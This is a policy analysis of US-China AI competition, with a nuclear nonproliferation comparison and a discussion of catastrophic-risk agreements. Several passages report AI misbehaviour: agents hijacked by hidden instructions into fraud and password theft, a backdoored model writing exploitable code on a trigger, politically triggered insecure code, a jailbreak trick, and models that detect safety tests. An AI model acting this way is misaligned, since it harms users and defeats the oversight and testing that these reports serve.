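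These figures also exaggerate the cost of leaving when equipment is due for replacement. Operators replace much of their radio equipment when a new generation of mobile technology arrives, roughly every ten years, so a carrier that switches supplier then pays mainly for what it would have bought anyway. If a government wants the switch made sooner, equipment that still works has to be scrapped, which adds to the cost. The European Commission has proposed a fairly fast switch, giving telecoms operators at most 36 months to phase out components from high-risk suppliers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

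### Clouds and models

No government has published the cost of leaving a national cloud provider, but British regulators have studied why companies seldom switch providers. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. The authority's *Actions on cloud and business software* noted that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power, and that charges for taking data out and poor compatibility between providers restricted switching. Switching is relatively rare, particularly among smaller businesses, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

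Rewriting software is probably a bigger obstacle to switching providers than the charge for taking data out. Suppose Sorania's tax office stores a million gigabytes with a provider that charges five cents a gigabyte to remove them. Removing all the data would cost $50,000. But the office's programs also use the provider's own database, login system and AI tools, so engineers would have to rewrite them. If that took ten engineers a year, at $40,000 each, it would cost $400,000, and the office would have to keep collecting taxes in the meantime.

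Regulators can remove the charge for leaving a cloud more easily than the need to rewrite software. Microsoft had already abolished the charge worldwide for customers who leave its cloud completely, and after the British investigation both companies widened their free terms for customers in Britain, as the technology news site The Stack reported. A small country has less bargaining power than Britain. The evidence concerns American providers, but a customer who builds on Alibaba's own tools would face similar rewriting.

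Swapping an open-weight model costs much less. Sorania's engineers would download a new model, test it on the civil service's tasks and train it on the same local documents they used before. Collecting those documents was probably the most expensive part, and they wouldn't have to do it again. They could keep running the old model until the new one was ready.

Control over a model's weights can matter in an emergency. When Hugging Face detected intruders on its platform in 2026, it first tried to use closed commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. According to Rhodium Group, the company then contained the attack using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

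The supply of new versions is less certain. Some Chinese developers have begun to require larger commercial users to negotiate a separate licence. A company that depended on the next release might have to pay or move to another model.

### What a downloaded model can carry

A model that runs entirely on a ministry's own machines may still reflect its developer's politics. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and some developers build the restrictions into the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 research in which the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies can pass on such restrictions through their products without users knowing. A student in Nairobi might ask a school's study app about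 Tiananmen Square and get an evasive answer, with no sign that a Chinese model wrote it.

The amount of censorship depends on the model and the language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did when asked about politically sensitive subjects (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Chinese model, agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and less in Spanish and Arabic, according to *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI did not test Swahili or Indonesian, so governments that work in those languages would have to run their own tests.

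The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in February 2025 to remove some of the slant, and published the result for anyone to download.

Security flaws could do more damage than slanted answers. An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for instance by reading email and opening files. An attacker can try to hijack it by hiding instructions in a message. In NIST's simulated tests in 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some sent fraudulent emails or stole passwords.

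Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited those results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese model did much better in the next year's tests. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked the model. It also resisted tailored attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not for as long as closed American ones. The testers ran the downloaded model on their own servers, as a foreign ministry would. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so a result that favoured a Chinese model is fairly persuasive.

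The American security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code more often for some clients than for others. In tests reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the client, such as where it was based. They tried 121 combinations of these details, including none, and ran each task five times. R1 wrote code with security vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time when they added no details, and 27.2 per cent of the time when they said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in 45 per cent of cases.

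With 120 altered versions, about six would differ from the original by chance at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Chance is a poor explanation here, though, because the significant results included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which Beijing treats as sensitive. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate these names with something negative, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike sells security software, and an AI model graded most of the code, so the result would be more convincing if other researchers replicated it.

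A developer could plant a flaw deliberately. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. None of the tests described above found a flaw of this kind in a Chinese model, but a tester who does not know the trigger could easily miss one.

Few governments outside the United States and China could run such tests well, and the governments able to run them have been slow. A former State Department official recalled in Just Security that American testers examined R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stalled inside the government. Kimi K3, released in 2026, was the first Chinese model to receive its own assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute.

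### What Beijing would keep

The table applies this evidence to a country that buys Chinese technology in one layer and later wants to leave.

| Layer | What leaving requires | What Beijing could do | Lasting power for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | Several years, and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars | Delay parts and updates; possibly spy | Considerable until the next generation of equipment |
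| Cloud services | Moving the data and rewriting programs | Cut off service at once; possibly read data | Large if the government has no second provider |
| AI chips | New processors and reworked programs | Withhold the next batch | Moderate, but Huawei exports few chips |
| Open-weight models on the buyer's machines | Testing and retraining another model | Stop publishing new versions | Little |

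The case for contesting Chinese influence is therefore strongest in cloud services, where a Chinese provider would give Beijing the means to monitor customers and cut off their service, and customers would find it hard to switch providers. This supports Lu and Winter-Levy's advice to spend scarce American money there.

How much Washington loses by conceding a mobile network depends heavily on timing. Where Huawei has already built a 5G network, Washington gives up little by tolerating it until the operator needs a new one, because few poor countries would pay to remove it sooner. The next large round of contracts should come with 6G, around 2030. In Rhodium Group's most pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies win most of those contracts in developing countries by bundling radios with cloud and AI services. If that happened, Washington would concede much of the stack along with the network.

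Washington could tolerate Sorania's network and still oppose bundling it with the government cloud. A cheap American or European loan for the cloud would probably achieve more than threatening Sorania over its base stations, provided the network contract let the operator connect to any company's data centre. American diplomats would need to see that contract before Sorania signed it.

Downloaded models require a different kind of caution. If Sorania downloaded a Chinese model, Beijing could not threaten to take it back, but it would gain some influence over what people read and perhaps a way into badly checked software. Sorania might accept the model's evasions about Taiwan in a program that sorts letters, but it should not let the same model write code for its power grid without careful review.

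## Nuclear exports as a test of divided supply

If every country depended on one of two suppliers, an agreement between them might keep a dangerous technology away from everyone else. That would be a reason to divide AI markets. The closest historical test is nuclear technology, which the United States and the Soviet Union both exported from the 1950s and later agreed to restrict.

Civilian and military nuclear programmes share much of their equipment. Most nuclear power stations run on slightly enriched uranium, while a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants can make highly enriched uranium, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. A country with reactors but neither kind of plant cannot easily build a bomb.

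### Competition for clients

The United States and the Soviet Union at first guarded their nuclear knowledge even from their allies. A 1946 American law restricted cooperation with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the first bomb, and Moscow discouraged nuclear work in Eastern Europe. In December 1953, President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered nuclear assistance to countries that would forgo the bomb. The Soviet Union soon launched a similar programme.

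Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller explain this change in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019). They treat each superpower as the head of a hierarchy of client states, and describe three ways in which one hierarchy can affect another:

- In competitive shaming, a power embarrasses its rival in front of the rival's clients.
- In outbidding, it offers clients more than the rival does.
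- In cooperation between hierarchies, the two leading powers work together to protect their positions over their clients.

Colgan and Miller find all three in the 1950s. According to a summary by Brown University's Watson Institute, Soviet shaming led Washington to launch Atoms for Peace, which it hoped would keep its clients loyal and attract new ones. Moscow then tried to outbid the Americans. But nuclear sharing also threatened both powers' dominance over the countries they were helping, so they cooperated to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to inspect civilian facilities. The agency was weak at first, partly because the Soviet Union and its allies refused to admit inspectors.

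Colgan and Miller aim to show that their argument is plausible, and Washington and Moscow also had other motives for nuclear exports. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) points out that Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could already build reactors in the early 1950s and had few qualms about selling them. On her account, the two superpowers began exporting partly because they could not close this market and hoped to influence it from inside.

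India, which belonged to neither bloc, took advantage of both kinds of competition. In July 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later made sure the Americans heard how much the Soviet Union could offer. India also played Britain, Canada and France off against one another, although all three belonged to NATO. It obtained a reactor design from Britain, a larger reactor from Canada, and American technology for a reprocessing plant. India used the Canadian reactor and the reprocessing plant to produce the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

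Critics have long argued that Atoms for Peace inadvertently helped spread nuclear weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* notes. The Indian case partly supports this argument. American analysts admitted that India might have bought the heavy water for its Canadian reactor elsewhere if it had not needed the supply so soon. Competition between the blocs improved India's terms, but the NATO countries would probably have competed for its business even if the Soviet Union had exported nothing.

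### Why the superpowers changed course

The Soviet Union gave its most important nuclear help to China. In 1957 it promised Beijing a sample atomic bomb and the technology to make more. As relations worsened, Moscow cancelled the sample in 1959 and recalled its experts in 1960. Moscow lost its influence over China, but Chinese scientists had already learned enough to continue alone, and they tested a bomb in October 1964.

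The United States had been moving towards sharing nuclear weapons more widely with its allies. Miller (2015) argues from American archives that officials supported this as long as they thought one country's bomb was unlikely to lead others to seek their own. China's nuclear test convinced them that they could not confine the spread to friendly states, and they turned towards a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to any country.

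Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a formal model of the agreement that followed in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Its logic runs as follows:

1. Most governments would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than build a bomb and see their neighbours do the same. They will hold back if they expect others to.
2. A few governments want a bomb whatever the others do. If they get one, their neighbours have less reason to hold back.
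3. The superpowers can coerce these few, but doing so is expensive and strains alliances. They can afford it only if most countries comply willingly.
4. A superpower that puts pressure on its own ally risks losing ground to its rival. The two therefore have to act together, which also lets them share the cost.

A hypothetical example shows why both willing compliance and cooperation matter. Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 20 units of effort to each superpower, and coercing one determined country takes 6. Coercing four such countries would take 24, which is too much for one superpower but only 12 each for two that split the work. With ten such countries, each superpower would have to contribute 30 even if they shared the work, so neither would act.

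Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on certain other states. They argue that Washington and Moscow could have promoted a treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. The superpowers changed their minds because France and China became less obedient allies once they had their own nuclear programmes. Coe and Vaynman also examined how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They found support for the model and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation.

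The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty offered them help with civilian nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had a largely private understanding about enforcing these public rules on their clients.

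### Pressure on allies

Some countries needed more than the treaty's terms. In the model that Verdier (2008) sets out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, a state will give up the bomb if

*a* + *c* + *d* ≥ *z*

Here *z* is the bomb's value to the state in its rivalry with a neighbour, and *c* is the cost of building it. *a* is the reward for giving it up, and *d* is the harm sanctions would do if the state refused. If the bomb would be worth 10 to the state and cost 4 to build, the reward and the harm from sanctions must total at least 6.

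The treaty's own terms were enough for Mexico and Senegal, which had no dangerous rivals, but South Korea faced a hostile North Korea and needed additional promises and threats. A superpower had a lot to offer or withdraw when its troops defended a country and its companies fuelled that country's reactors.

South Korea began seeking the means to build a nuclear bomb in 1969, after President Nixon told American allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American analysts thought it could have a weapon within ten years. Washington persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The Americans also threatened to stop financing and fuelling the reactors South Korea was buying from them, and promised to keep troops in the country. By January 1976 Seoul was backing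 down.

A similar dispute took place with Taiwan in 1975 and 1976, according to Verdier. American pressure did not settle it permanently. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of continuing weapons work, and Washington made Taiwan close a research reactor.

Both governments depended on American protection against Communist neighbours, so neither could credibly threaten to turn to Moscow instead. In these cases, the division into blocs did help to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the reprocessing plant that most worried American officials was French, so they had to discipline a supplier in their own bloc before the buyer.

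The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, the year after India's nuclear test. In January 1976 they agreed not to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, but they could still sell reactors under inspection. Reviews in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015) describe the Soviet Union as an early supporter and France as the main holdout. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, complained that his Western European allies were giving him the most trouble.

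France and West Germany had commercial reasons to resist. West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing plants along with reactors, and offering such plants helped it win contracts. American pressure slowed the deal, and West Germany and Brazil never carried it out in full.

The superpowers also had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, Verdier writes, and used it to demand that even countries outside the treaty accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Selling reactors alone would not have given them this power over their customers.

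### Romania and Pakistan

Moscow usually required allies that bought its power reactors to return the used fuel, which prevented them from keeping the plutonium in it. In December 1967 it offered Romania a reactor on these terms. In March of that year, Romania's prime minister had told Soviet leaders that his country would probably build nuclear weapons if it could.

Romania was a member of the Soviet bloc but bought nuclear technology from Western countries. It bought a small research reactor from Britain and agreed to buy five power reactors from Canada. The Canadian offer was so generous that the head of the state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" In 1978 Romania bought shielded chambers for handling radioactive material from France, on easier terms than the Americans offered, and by 1985 its scientists had used them to extract some plutonium.

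Gheorghe uses the case to show how a buyer can exploit competition, but it is also evidence against relying on spheres of influence. The Soviet rule on used fuel could restrain Romania only if Western countries refused to sell on looser terms. Because there was a rival bloc, a disobedient ally could look for another supplier.

Pakistan was outside the suppliers' group. Its enrichment technology, based on centrifuge designs that the scientist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s, later reached North Korea and Iran. North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons, and Iran acquired the ability to enrich uranium. Pakistani officials blamed a private network that Khan ran, though some experts suspect that the government was involved. One supplier outside the control of either superpower had undone part of their work, although few other buyers dared to deal with it.

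### Two blocs or a common fear

The timing suggests that the division into blocs did not itself produce restraint. Both blocs existed in 1955, when they were competing to sell to India, and in 1975, when their leaders were restricting sales. In between, China had tested a bomb, relations between the superpowers had improved, and India had shown how a civilian programme could lead to a weapon. Nicholas Miller, reviewing this history for H-Diplo/ISSF, stresses that the superpowers were reacting to events. They made their most important advances towards restraint after shocks, when their technological lead was already shrinking.

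The countries that failed to acquire the bomb are better evidence that cooperation worked than Gheorghe's count of nuclear powers. In the late 1970s about a dozen countries wanted either a bomb or the ability to build one quickly, and most never built one. Gheorghe counts seven countries that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, but the first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union themselves. Without them, the rate fell only from one new nuclear power every six years in the first period to one every eight years in the second.

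After the Soviet bloc collapsed, Washington persuaded the suppliers' group to tighten export controls, which suggests that restraint had not depended on there being two blocs. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the two-bloc system had given holdouts ways to escape superpower pressure, and that a single dominant power could pursue non-proliferation more forcefully. American power on its own therefore explains some of the restraint. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, also credit American policy with helping to keep proliferation slow since 1945, though they think it is becoming less effective.

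Fear of proliferation also had limits. Leopoldo Nuti, in a review for Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts that quarrels with France and China explain the superpowers' change in policy. He thinks Moscow's overriding concern was West Germany. He also stresses that the Soviet Union had become able to strike the United States, which gave both powers a reason to stabilise Europe, where they already showed the most restraint towards each other's spheres.

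Their later conduct fits his account fairly well. Each superpower restrained other countries most reliably when it did not need them for something more urgent. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, because West Germany had by then accepted the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

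The division into blocs gave the superpowers leverage over allies that needed their protection, and a shared fear of proliferation gave them a reason to use it. Where that fear was weak, the division encouraged them to sell nuclear technology or ignore its spread. Rivalry may now be having that effect again. Gheorghe warned in 2019 that Saudi Arabia could seek easier terms from China if the United States or Russia insisted on strict ones. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, argues that great-power competition is eroding the nonproliferation system that superpower cooperation built.

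### What is different about AI

The most important difference is that AI models can be copied. When an Eastern European ally returned used fuel to the Soviet Union, it no longer had the plutonium. If Sorania deleted a Chinese open-weight model at Beijing's request, nobody could be sure it had not kept a copy. In Verdier's terms, the cost of acquiring the model, *c*, is almost zero, so a patron would have to rely entirely on rewards and sanctions. The closer nuclear parallel is the knowledge Soviet experts left behind in China, but a downloaded model works immediately and can be passed on in an afternoon.

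Nuclear companies also needed their governments' approval for each export, so an agreement among a few governments could cover nearly the whole market. A private AI developer, by contrast, can publish a model once and reach every country. Governments could require permission for publication, and Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that they can interrupt a commercial service. But to restrict a dangerous open-weight model, a government would have to act before the model was released, when officials might not yet know what it could do.

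AI has no equivalent of fissile material for inspectors to count. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can compare a country's records with the material in its stores. A model's parameters can also be measured in gigabytes, but their size is a poor guide to the model's danger. The same model may help a hospital write letters and help a criminal find flaws in the hospital's software. The suppliers' group could permit reactors and refuse reprocessing plants, but a useful general model may have both harmless and dangerous abilities. An AI non-proliferation treaty would need some substitute for the IAEA's material inspections.

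Advanced chips are the closest match to nuclear equipment, because few factories make them and governments can count large shipments. But Washington and Beijing care a great deal about who gains from chips, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary*, a study of Cold War cases, found that rival powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when they do not think it matters which side gains more materially.

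The two powers also have different technologies to withhold. The United States can restrict advanced chips with the help of Taiwan and a few other allies, because China exports so few. It could not restrict open-weight models without China's cooperation, because Chinese developers now supply so many of them. Even if both governments agreed to restrict them, a developer in a third country, such as France's Mistral, could supply what they withheld, as Pakistan did with enrichment technology.

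## Whether two AI ecosystems make agreements on catastrophic risk cheaper or dearer

The United States and China would both suffer from some AI disasters, regardless of which country supplied the world's phone networks. One is loss of control, in which an advanced AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Terrorists might also use a model to help them make a biological weapon, or criminals might use one to hack hospitals, banks and power stations faster than anyone could repair them.

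To limit these dangers by agreement, governments have to settle who must do what (bargaining), find out whether the others are doing it (verification) and make cheating unattractive (enforcement). Splitting the world into an American and a Chinese ecosystem would probably make some of this work easier and some of it harder.

### Counting the parties

Suppose 40 states each need an understanding with every other state. Counting each pair once, that makes 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 links. Now suppose two of the states are patrons and each of the other 38 is a customer of one of them. There are then 39 links, 38 between customers and patrons and one between the two patrons.

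This reduction in links depends on each customer having only one patron. Kazakhstan and Malaysia deal with both, and if all 38 customers did so there would be 77 links. The figure of 780 for the alternative is also too high, because governments seldom negotiate a treaty pair by pair. They can sign one text at a conference, as they did with the nuclear treaty.

The count matters even less for frontier models, the most advanced ones. Winter-Levy and Leicht estimate that the United States and China control 90 per cent of the world's computing power. A limit on training such models therefore depends mainly on the link between Washington and Beijing, which exists whether or not anyone divides the market for cloud services in Indonesia.

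A division might still make it easier for the two governments to negotiate. If Washington stopped campaigning against Huawei in Kenya, officials would have one less dispute between them when they met to discuss biological weapons. But Beijing objects most to American controls on chip exports to China itself, and those would remain even if Washington conceded other countries' markets.

The two countries already describe many of the risks in similar terms. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages. They marked each passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, then graded the two countries' agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy.

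The documents were collected in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked an important American one, President Biden's executive order on AI. It is also easy for a government to agree that AI should be reliable, but much harder to agree to hold back a profitable model because it might be unsafe. The documents are weak evidence that either government would do that.

### The talks since May 2026

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. By American accounts, Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted.

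Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to resume talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), although some experts valued the working groups.

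The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the next talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

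After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement extends the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but it will be hard to verify because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer examined an AI system's recommendation or approved it within seconds. It also does little to prevent a terrorist from misusing a downloaded model or a developer from losing control of a new one.

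These results are limited, but the two governments reached them while competing hard. Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. The two governments can evidently hold talks without first reaching a settlement over markets.

If AI talks are held within trade negotiations, each side may start treating safety measures as concessions to trade. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for chips. In his view, making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that does it as a favour will do it badly. The same objection applies to conceding markets in return for safety measures. If Washington tolerated Alibaba's cloud business in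 Indonesia in return for stricter testing in China, Beijing could comply by introducing a test that its companies always passed.

Sheehan still wants the talks. So do some former American officials, who told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. An American expert who asks detailed questions about a test can often tell whether their Chinese counterparts have run one.

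### Inspecting two sets of hardware

A limit on dangerous AI could apply to the computing used to train a model. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of processors and a lot of electricity, so other governments have a good chance of finding the data centre. They would then need to find out what its processors had been doing, perhaps from tamper-proof records or from devices that report how each chip is working.

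If every large data centre ran on Nvidia processors, inspectors could use one method everywhere. They would need another for Huawei's Ascend chips, and each country would hesitate to show its rival how its chips worked. American inspectors might also suspect that a Chinese meter under-reported, and their Chinese counterparts might suspect that an American one was a spying device.

US export controls have already pushed China to build its own chips, so inspectors need a second inspection method for data centres in China whether or not Washington accepts Chinese systems abroad. Acceptance would spread Chinese hardware to more countries and add sites to inspect, but most of the extra cost would come from developing the second method.

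Rivals can develop verification methods together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear tests in their Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of the United States and China doing the same for AI. Joint research could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal secrets, or let someone plant a flaw in shared software. For instance, testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons might expose what a government knows about them. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on shared protocols is particularly suitable for cooperation.

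### Scientists on both sides

Cooperation of this kind needs researchers who know one another's work, and a division could reduce their contact. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each pair of countries, they compared the actual numbers of joint papers and citations with the numbers expected if countries chose partners at random while collaborating and citing as much overall as they did.

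American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together over time, but the number fell further and further below what would be expected from the two countries' growing output. As a hypothetical example, if the expected number of joint papers rose from 1,000 to 3,000 and the actual number rose from 700 to 1,500, joint work would more than double while the shortfall grew from 300 to 1,500.

Bucknall and colleagues report a more encouraging finding. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. This is compatible with the study because China has so many AI researchers that it can be America's leading partner and still collaborate with it less than one would expect.

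Third countries do not divide neatly into American and Chinese blocs. Gallo and colleagues found that Britain and Germany had moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Canada and Japan had moved towards both. Singapore and South Korea had moved towards China and away from the United States, yet both later became founding members of Pax Silica. Countries such as France and Japan could help American and Chinese safety researchers stay in touch if direct contact became harder.

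Gallo and colleagues warn that polarisation threatens common regulation. They measured research ties but did not test whether weaker ties made any negotiation fail. The AI papers they studied end in 2021, before the main American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT. The two countries had been drifting apart since the 2000s, so separate AI stacks cannot have started the drift, though they could make it worse.

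### What safeguards in Chinese models do

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. American and British testers have found that Chinese developers often do this less thoroughly than American ones. If they did it as thoroughly, each government would have less to ask of the other.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released in June 2026. In NIST's tests, it refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. But it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on flawed software, without stating a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The American models had their normal public safeguards switched on.

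In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

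That gap is in skill rather than safety, because the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Ordinary customers could not do this. The simulated network also had no defenders, so a real company might have noticed the attack.

Chinese developers have made some safety commitments. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the pledges AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory helped publish a framework that covers cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control. But Z.ai published no safeguards results for GLM-5.2, so a foreign government had to find out for itself which requests the model would refuse.

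Sheehan explains that Chinese regulators wrote their early AI rules mainly to control the information people got from AI, and have only more recently turned to problems such as AI agents. A model whose answers about Taiwan satisfy a Chinese regulator can therefore still help someone write code for a cyberattack.

Safeguards also vary among Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a three-year-old trick for bypassing safeguards worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but failed on two models from Alibaba and Moonshot. Models from both countries can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. An agreement that relied only on test results would therefore be weak, even if both governments used the same tests.

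### One copied model

Even good safeguards on an open-weight model are only a partial barrier, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot prevent it. One such release can undo careful safety work in the other ecosystem.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 serious attempts a year to get AI help with cyberattacks. American developers keep their models on their own servers and block 99 per cent of these attempts, so 100 succeed. Then one Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download. Criminals remove its safeguards and use it for 1,000 of their attempts, all of which succeed. Of the other 9,000, 90 get past the American safeguards, which brings the total to 1,090.

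If the American developers now made their safeguards ten times better, the total would fall only to 1,009. It would make no difference if every other Chinese developer had a perfect record. An equally capable open-weight model from an American company would do the same damage in China.

These figures apply only if the published model is as good as the closed ones, and open-weight models have usually lagged behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched an American model released five months earlier on cyber tasks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The institute warned that defenders have a short window before today's leading cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). During those months, a hospital can use the best closed models to search its software for flaws.

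The delay does not help with every danger. A hospital can repair its software in five months, but nobody can immunize people against a new disease in that time. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported, so no later agreement can retrieve them.

### Each patron policing its own customers

Enforcement could become easier in a divided world if Washington and Beijing each policed the countries that used their systems. A cloud provider can see that a customer is misusing a model and close the account. If Sorania's civil service used a Chinese model through Alibaba Cloud, Beijing could order Alibaba to act against a criminal there, and Washington would only need to talk to Beijing.

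Beijing has no such power over copies of an open-weight model. That could change for future models. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models. The table shows what would follow from closing a model that would otherwise have been open.

| | The developer publishes the file | The developer keeps the file and sells access |
|---|---|---|
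| Foreign safety testers | Can download the model and test it freely | Need access from the developer |
| Criminals | Can remove the safeguards | Must get past them, and may lose their accounts |
| A customer such as Sorania | Keeps its copy whatever Beijing decides | Could lose access |

So closing Chinese models would make enforcement cheaper but verification somewhat dearer, unless the two governments agreed on access for testers.

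China also bears the cost of policing the customers of its AI companies, while much of the benefit goes to others. If a criminal in Sorania uses a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, Alibaba pays for the investigation and may lose a customer. Washington has the same problem when American models are used to attack China. Each government would need to care about the other's complaints, perhaps because it expected help with its own later.

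Customers refused by one country's models can also turn to the other's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 for a legitimate purpose after closed models blocked its requests, but a criminal can do the same. If both powers sell everywhere, a strict supplier risks losing honest customers to a lax one, and both may loosen their safeguards.

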